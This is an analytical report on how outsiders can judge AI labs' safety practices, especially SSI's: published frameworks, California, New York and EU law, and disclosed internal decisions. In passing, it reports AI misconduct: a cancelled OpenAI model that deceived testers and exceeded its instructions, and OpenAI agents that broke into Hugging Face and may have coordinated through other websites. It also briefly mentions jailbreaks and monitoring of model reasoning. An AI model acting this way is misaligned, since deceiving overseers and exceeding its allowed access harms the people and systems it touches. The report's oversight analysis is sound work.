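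## Published safety policies and research, and their absence

A lab can publish the rules it intends to follow when a model turns out to be dangerous, even if it won't describe how it guards its weights. Many labs now publish such rules in a safety framework. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more have since joined.

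SSI has not published a framework. How much outsiders miss as a result depends on how closely the labs that have one follow it.

### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 frameworks. Most of them rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model had them. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic tests its models against the threshold and adds safeguards or stops if a model comes too close.

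The table below gives METR's counts, with a judgment of how much an outsider could check in each case.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Whether the wording is precise enough to tell when a model has crossed one |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Very little beyond faults visible from the internet |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | A good deal, by trying to get around them |
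| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Whether the model came out, but not whether it should have |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Almost nothing |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Something, by running other tests after release |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Dates, if the company reports them |
| Accountability, such as outside or board oversight | 12 | The names of outside reviewers, if the company gives them |
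| Procedure for updates | 12 | Changes to the text, if old versions remain available |

Most of what outsiders can check about a lab's safety practices depends on the lab releasing a model. If SSI published a safety framework without releasing a model, outsiders could examine the framework's wording and watch for changes, but could check little else.

Some rules would also have little effect at a lab that releases nothing. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold. SSI could adopt that rule and not have to apply it for years. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

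Published safety frameworks are often loosely worded. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding, and three members of the group had helped to set that standard in an earlier paper, so the absolute scores probably matter less than the gaps between companies. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

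The gap was widest for risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best practices there would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Companies could publish such rules while revealing few secrets, so this gap is hard to excuse.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, so outsiders cannot show that a company has broken its commitment.

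### From a written rule to an actual decision

Suppose a lab publishes a policy saying it will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons and withhold any model that is too dangerous. Somebody has to turn this policy into specific tests with a pass mark. Staff then need time and computing power to run the tests on the right version of the model. Finally, an executive has to accept a bad result when doing so may mean giving up a launch. Outsiders can read the policy and see whether the lab released the model, but they usually see none of these steps.

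The process can fail before anyone runs a test. xAI's framework sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so a test could reveal a danger without anyone having to act on it.

Staff can also run the right tests on a slightly different model from the one the lab releases. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model's summary card didn't mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the card would have assumed that the company had tested the exact model it released.

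Even after a well-run test, someone must decide whether to release the model. The Index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for allowing its leadership to override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a position similar to a chief risk officer in any detail, and that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Without an auditor, a company may not know whether its staff follow the framework.

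The Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind answered "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", and OpenAI "implementation in progress". Z.ai said it had no framework. The institute's table appears to list these answers under the right companies, since Google's answer names Google's own framework and Z.ai is the only one of the five without one.

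Google DeepMind would rank first on these answers and OpenAI last among the four companies with frameworks, but the reviewers gave OpenAI's framework a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. A company can finish implementing a modest framework sooner than an ambitious one, and OpenAI may have been more candid. Google DeepMind's answer also covers only the measures required by its policy and "the risks we have detected", so it could be true even if the company lacked a safeguard against a danger it hasn't yet detected.

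The survey asked companies that chose "substantially" to state what was missing and when they expected to finish. The published answers from Anthropic and Meta state neither. The institute's previous edition had reported that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributed this mainly to uneven depth, specificity and quality of implementation.

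The institute also asked whether companies have a written policy of telling an outside authority about models too dangerous to release, which the public might never hear about. OpenAI appears to have answered that it has none, which fits the institute's recommendation that it commit to notifying authorities. Google DeepMind wrote that it aims to share relevant information with governments where this would make frontier AI safer.

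### Weakened pledges to pause

A pledge to stop is probably the hardest part of a framework to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework.

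Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers may therefore want to discount the panel's view that these changes undermined frameworks across the industry. The changes to the texts themselves are harder to dispute, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from version 3.0 (February 2026) onwards.

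A serious argument for the change is that if a careful lab pauses alone, a less careful competitor may overtake it and leave the world no safer. But if every company's limits depend on its competitors' limits, one company weakening its limits gives the others a reason to do the same. The reviewers warned of such a race to the bottom.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The institute notes that each proposal depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify. None of the companies has promised to go first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause.

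These retreats are good evidence that a pledge made while a danger is remote poorly predicts what a company will do when the danger is closer. But outsiders could see the retreats because the companies had published their pledges. SSI has published no pledge to pause, so if its leaders have become less willing to stop since 2024, the public has no earlier text to compare with their current view.

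### Which labs have published a framework

By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had not yet kept their Seoul promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The remaining two of the 20 signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published other documents about AI governance or safety.

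Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in mid-2026. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their weights, because their business customers decide how to deploy the models and which safety controls to add. That is a reasonable point about some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't publish the tests it runs before releasing weights it can't take back.

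Thinking Machines, which also releases weights, has published such an account in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes how the company tested its first two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and misuse. Four outside organisations then tested them before release: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also retrained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

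The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open models already available. That comparison doesn't establish that any of the models is safe. But readers can check far more of this account than of a typical framework, because they know which organisations did the outside testing and can download the models and repeat some of the tests.

Thinking Machines calls the post "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". It plans a more detailed one with stop conditions, but for now it doesn't state what would make it hold a model back.

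Reflection AI, another startup that builds open models, says in a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, that it has published an "Open Safety Framework" and a technical report on the safety of its model Beam. If so, at least 13 companies have published a framework, or 14 if the Thinking Machines post counts.

SSI may be absent because it has no release to justify. Thinking Machines published its account in connection with a release, and SSI may see no need to publish one until it has something to launch. As with job advertisements, small size doesn't explain the absence, since Magic has published a policy promising to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying frontier coding models. METR also offers example frameworks that a company can adapt, including one for developers that have not yet reached the frontier.

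### What safety papers show

Unlike a framework, which describes what a lab intends to do, a research paper reports completed work. A lab that publishes a careful, replicable experiment on deceptive models almost certainly employs people who know how to run such experiments. Other labs can use the findings. But the paper usually doesn't show whether the lab applies the method to its own most capable models.

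To estimate the worst that an attacker could do with gpt-oss, whose weights it released, OpenAI trained the model to be good at dangerous biological and hacking tasks, then published a paper on the results. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had not trained GPT-5.5 this way. That was sensible, since OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's weights and outsiders can't freely retrain it. OpenAI instead tested a version of GPT-5.5 that doesn't refuse requests. But someone who had read only the paper might have assumed that OpenAI tested its flagship models in the same way as gpt-oss.

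Labs can also break their own advice by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes in this reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI advised developers in published research not to train models this way. In May 2026 it reported that it had accidentally done so, to a limited extent, with some released models. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

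This accident suggests that a company can understand a danger well enough to publish research on it and still need somebody to check every training run. It doesn't suggest that the research was insincere. OpenAI found and disclosed the fault itself, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it otherwise.

A lab can strengthen this evidence by reporting how its methods performed on a named model. OpenAI's system cards now include tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, so readers can connect that research to particular releases.

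SSI has published no papers on any subject. Its lack of safety papers would raise an obvious question about its priorities if it had published many papers on capabilities.

### Who has to publish by law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, made publishing a framework compulsory, but only for "large frontier developers". A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

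A lab with modern hardware can pass the computing threshold quickly. If an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, one of the buildings at Abilene, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (127,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

SSI hasn't announced whether it has started a training run of that size, but it will probably start one once it has the Nvidia systems. It seems less likely to meet the revenue threshold, because it has no product to sell and the $8 billion it has raised is investment, not revenue. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and there is no public sign that it does.

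SSI would therefore be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also could not stop employees who handle such risks from warning the authorities. When it released a model, it would have to publish a short report with facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It would not have to include a summary of its risk assessments, which is required only of large developers.

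These duties would reveal very little to the public. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. SSI might have to report an incident in which an unreleased model deceives its developers to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in 2027.

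SB 53's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, also applies only to large developers, so SSI would have a legal duty to report an incident but would face no fine under the act for failing to. The ban on false statements would also be hard to enforce against SSI's claim that safety remains "ahead" of capability. Even if a court treated this as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, the claim is too vague to disprove easily, and the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

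One part of SB 53 is especially relevant to a lab that releases nothing. It requires a company to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, normally every three months. But this requirement also applies only to large developers, and SSI is exempt because it has no revenue.

New York has moved towards the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an extensive revision on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The revision defines large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison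 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

That change matters a lot for a lab like SSI, which could meet a test based on spending without selling anything. Spending on computers also tends to leave more traces than a private company's revenue, so outsiders could more easily have checked who was covered.

The revised act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties, which again apply only to large developers, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SSI's announced offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so the act may not apply to it unless it uses computers in New York.

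The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold, and its computing threshold is ten times lower. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, and can show compliance by signing the act's Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The public may see less, since companies need to publish summaries only where necessary. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, takes the same approach.

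These duties depend on a company putting its model on the EU market, and the act exempts research and development before then. A company planning a European release may have to notify the European Commission earlier, as soon as it knows that a model will pass the threshold. SSI has announced no release anywhere, so it probably has no duties under the act.

The table shows how all three laws apply to a lab that has started a training run above 10²⁶ operations but has no revenue and no released model.

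| Duty | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No, because it has no revenue | No, because it has no revenue | No, because it has no model on the market |
| Publish a report on the model | Only on release | Only on release | No |
| Report critical incidents to the authorities | Yes, but without a fine | Yes, if the model has a link to New York, but without a fine | No |
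| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, but without a fine | Yes, if the model has a link to New York, but without a fine | No |

California may eventually close the gap. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced companies. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify which companies qualify. SSI is well resourced by any ordinary standard, but the Legislature would have to change the law for any update to take effect.

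SB 53 allows fines against a large developer that breaks its own framework. The company can reduce this risk by following the framework more closely or by promising less in it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, addresses the requirements in California and the EU. But OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

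Two documents may just be easier to manage than one, but they could also leave a company's more ambitious promises out of the one a court would enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation of SB 53.

### When signing a code changes little

The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Its members had to sign up, but in the early years they faced no outside audits and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

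King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members behaved better. They compared the toxic releases that American plants must report to the government with the amount expected for each plant's size and industry, following members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Companies with worse pollution records were also more likely to join, so membership was a poor way to identify clean companies.

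Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data up to 2001 and a method designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But their companion study found that membership made industrial accidents considerably less likely.

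The difference may exist because an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI labs behave similarly, they may follow the parts of their frameworks that protect their own property, such as security for model weights, more faithfully than the parts that mainly protect the public.

The comparison is not exact. The law made both members and non-members report their toxic releases, so researchers could compare the two groups, though the plants supplied the figures themselves. There is no similar public record of how carefully AI labs test their models, which makes it harder to show whether frameworks work.

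Defenders of frameworks can reply that a written commitment is useful even from a half-hearted company, because others can hold the company to it. An employee who objects to a rushed launch can point to the rule it would break. Because earlier pledges were public, journalists could report that four companies had weakened theirs. California's attorney general can now sue a large developer for breaking its framework.

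This reply is persuasive where a framework is specific, but much weaker where a company has promised only to "consider" something, because an employee or a court would struggle to prove that it hadn't. Under these laws, only the attorneys general of California and New York can seek civil penalties when a company breaks its framework, so the threat of penalties depends heavily on how willing they are to sue. At SSI, an employee who thought the lab was taking too many risks would have no published rule to cite, only the company's statement that safety will always remain "ahead".

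## How internal safety decisions have come to light

The public occasionally learns of a safety decision that a lab made in private. Outsiders can then check whether the signs they had at the time, such as pledges, hires and papers, were a good guide to what the lab did. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, and one of them involved Sutskever, who now runs SSI.

### The computing power that never arrived

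In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Outsiders had reason to take the promise seriously, and they had more reason in December, when the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the promised 20%, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (*Fortune*, 21 May 2024), published days after both of the team's leaders had left. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between quarterly budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests.

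Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, but another said the team had been short of chips from the start. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's brief summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

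Even the team didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had promised it each year. One source said nobody had explained whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI was not yet behind when it dissolved the team. The pledge also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's total had since quadrupled, the full 20% would have been 5% of the new total.

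OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but it later said it continued to uphold the commitment. This is hard to reconcile with the end of the team unless the 20% was for safety work across the whole company. But the original announcement had tied it to the new team.

For about ten months, the public had little reason to doubt the promise. The first strong sign of trouble was the departures of May 2024, about a week before Kahn's article. Staff who knew earlier had good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Kahn's sources still insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

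### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and soon followed it with two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). It planned to release an improved version of Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch, and the company confirmed it the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had also gone beyond what testers asked without checking back for further directions.

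The news therefore came out before the planned release, but OpenAI hasn't said how long it had known about the problem. It is also unclear whether OpenAI volunteered the news. Jain spoke to the *Journal* on the record, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), but she may have been responding to a leak.

No public evidence had pointed to this decision. If the *Journal* hadn't reported it and OpenAI had stayed silent, outsiders might have noticed only that GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear, and they could not have inferred a failed safety test from that.

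The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch because of a test result, but weaker evidence of what it would do with more at stake. OpenAI already had a new flagship on the market, so dropping an upgrade was probably a smaller loss than dropping its only strong model would have been. Cancelling a launch also doesn't by itself stop employees from using a model, although Jain said the company wants its models to be safe during internal use too.

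OpenAI had publicised a similar decision in August, when it chose to tell one outlet first that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's own written account is the only evidence outsiders have that it also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted a large run on 28 August under stricter security requirements.

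### Two accounts of three dismissals

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. An outsider could reasonably have taken this as a sign that OpenAI's staff were free to talk to inspectors.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October other outlets had covered the story, including Tech Times UK, whose article *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals a week later, after the researchers posted a letter to its safety oversight groups.

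OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

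The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

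Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can break a reasonable rule about confidential material while telling an inspector something important about safety. To judge the case, an outsider would need to read the messages and the policy, and know how OpenAI had treated others who broke the same rule. None of this is public, so the dismissals are much better evidence of a serious conflict than of who was right.

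The researchers' dismissals may also reduce what outsiders learn in future. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Even employees who don't know who was right about the dismissals may conclude that talking to an evaluator can be risky.

### Reporters, victims, senators and courts

Employees know the most about a lab's decisions, but they usually need a journalist to publish what they know without naming them. A careful journalist will want several sources who agree. Kahn had six, and the same number of people would be about 12% of SSI's staff.

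Outsiders can also discover a failure because it harms them. Fortune (2026) reports that the main part of the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

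In this case the victim noticed before the lab did, so the lab hadn't been hiding what it knew. SSI could be exposed this way only if one of its models reached someone else's systems.

Legislators can question a company publicly. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it learned that its agents may have used other websites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. The letter cited researchers who suggested that OpenAI knew by June about the hijacking of a German website. In an earlier letter, Senator Schatz's office asked whether OpenAI itself follows the anti-retaliation rules it imposes on its suppliers. A company can decline to answer, though a refusal may attract attention. Regulators with legal powers can get more information, but much of it stays confidential, such as the incident reports that California collects.

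A court can order a company to hand over documents or make its executives testify. Litigation can therefore reveal facts that a company would rather keep private, as in the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines. But someone needs grounds to sue, and a judge may keep sensitive documents sealed. A company with a popular chatbot has millions of users who might sue, whereas SSI has none, so its most likely opponents in court are employees, investors, business partners and governments.

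### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, the California law on frontier developers, bars a company from retaliating against an employee who reports a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own managers, or certain colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

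An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard could matter a great deal when a company says it punished the employee for breaching confidentiality.

But the act's list of recipients doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. Even if SB 53 had existed in 2024, it would not have protected Kahn's sources for talking to him, and it doesn't specifically protect messages to METR. Reporting a broken promise about computing power might not be protected either, because an employee would have to connect the shortage to a specific danger.

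The protection applies to every frontier developer, even one without a product or revenue, so it would cover SSI once the company started a training run above 10²⁶ operations. But only large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, so an SSI employee might have to report theirs to either a manager or the attorney general.

The act also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are fairly easy to identify at a lab with a separate safety team. But SSI says it develops safety and capability together, so a court might find that the act covers most of its researchers or very few. Other staff would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a reckless decision to continue a training run may be legal.

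### What Nvidia's inspection was for

Nvidia is the one outside company that has publicly described seeing SSI's closely guarded research. In their joint announcement, Nvidia and SSI reported no safety assessment and didn't mention any model tests, findings about how SSI protects its weights, or discussion of who could stop a training run. Nvidia may have asked about all of these, but the public has no way to know.

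An investor reading a company's documents wants to know whether the research is likely to work and what it might be worth. A safety auditor could read the same documents to find out how the research could go wrong, whether the company would notice, and what would happen next. An investor who dislikes the answers can negotiate a lower price or walk away without telling anyone, but an audit is of little use to the public unless the auditor can report bad news to somebody outside the company.

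Nvidia also had reasons to invest that had nothing to do with safety. It sells SSI computers, and the two companies plan to use SSI's ideas about the future of AI to improve Nvidia's computing platforms. Nvidia would get much the same benefits whether or not SSI red-teams its models well.

The two kinds of inspection overlap. An investor with billions of dollars at stake has reason to care whether a thief could copy the research, and Nvidia's engineers can probably tell serious alignment work from a slogan. Nvidia's investment is therefore decent evidence that SSI has research an expert found promising, but it reveals very little about SSI's decision procedures.

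### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a safety inspection. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

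METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of Anthropic's report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. It also had confidential material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

With this access, the reviewers found faults that an ordinary reader would have missed. The lowest risk employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at zero would have ticked the same box. Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

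METR saw only summaries of these follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it couldn't read the exchanges to check. It also didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave the confidential evidence out of its public report.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. METR wrote that without such outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information. Reviewers at SSI would have no record of public use, so they would need deeper access than METR had at Anthropic to reach an equally confident conclusion.

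Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and it also had a general right to veto publication. It made no redactions and allowed publication about nine weeks after the review began. METR prepared a second version to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but METR (2026) recommends reading the original, which treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue.

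Anthropic let an unflattering review appear, which counts in its favour. But vetoes can distort the public evidence even if one company never uses its own, because readers don't hear about reviews that other companies block.

METR obtained better terms for a wider exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the final report. They could still redact their own confidential information, and until they had approved such information for publication, they could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

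Other inspectors have run into similar limits:

- Redwood Research published findings from an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It changed some of the emphasis and tone of its account in response to OpenAI's comments, and it didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication.
- Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).
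- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of its August 2026 risk report but had not done so, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The public is more likely to hear about a safety decision if it made someone angry. Employees who saw an executive overrule the testers, or who lost their jobs, have a motive to talk to reporters. Those who watched a careful test lead to a sensible delay have little reason to, and a reporter might not find much of a story in it.

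Outsiders can get a distorted picture of a lab if its bad safety decisions are more likely to become public than its sound ones. Suppose a lab makes 90 sound safety decisions and 10 bad ones in a year, and that 2% of the sound decisions and 40% of the bad ones become public. Outsiders will hear of about two sound decisions and four bad ones. Suppose another lab makes 50 sound decisions and 50 bad ones. The same 2% of its sound decisions become public, but only 4% of the bad ones do, because its staff are afraid to talk. Outsiders will hear of one sound decision and two bad ones. About two thirds of the known decisions are bad at both labs, and the second lab has half as many scandals even though it made five times as many bad decisions.

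Companies add a bias in the other direction, because they can publicise the decisions that make them look good. OpenAI's slowdown in August and its pause in training became public this way. Neither side has much reason to publicise routine work, such as a test that turned up no problems or a small fault fixed the same afternoon. Such work probably makes up most safety practice, and it would be the best guide to a lab's habits.

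The same problem affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI made all three of the decisions described at the start of this section, but this does not show that it is the least careful lab. It has a large staff, many former employees and a lot of press attention, and it let in outside investigators after the Hugging Face incident. A small, secretive lab could have made worse decisions without any of them becoming public.

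To find out how often a lab's practice is good, someone would have to examine decisions that neither the company nor its critics had picked. METR's exercise with four companies is a step in that direction because METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company has a release planned. METR tentatively plans another round for late 2026. Companies would still decide whether to take part. SSI was not in the first round.

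## What can be concluded from silence

SSI has published no safety framework and no safety research, and nobody has found a security job advertisement from it. This could mean that the company neglects safety, or only that it publishes almost nothing. To judge which is more likely, outsiders need to compare how often careful and careless labs stay silent. They can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate how likely it is that SSI neglects safety.

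### How far a missing policy should move an estimate

The rule is simplest when written with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls evidence neutral if it is equally probable either way. The ratio is then 1, and the estimate does not change.

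Suppose an outsider starts at 50% that a secretive lab's safety practice is good. Suppose also that such a lab would have no published safety policy with probability 0.6 if its practice is good and 0.9 if it is poor. These figures are illustrative, like those in the other examples below, because nobody has measured the real ones. When the outsider finds no policy, the calculation is:

1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 2/3

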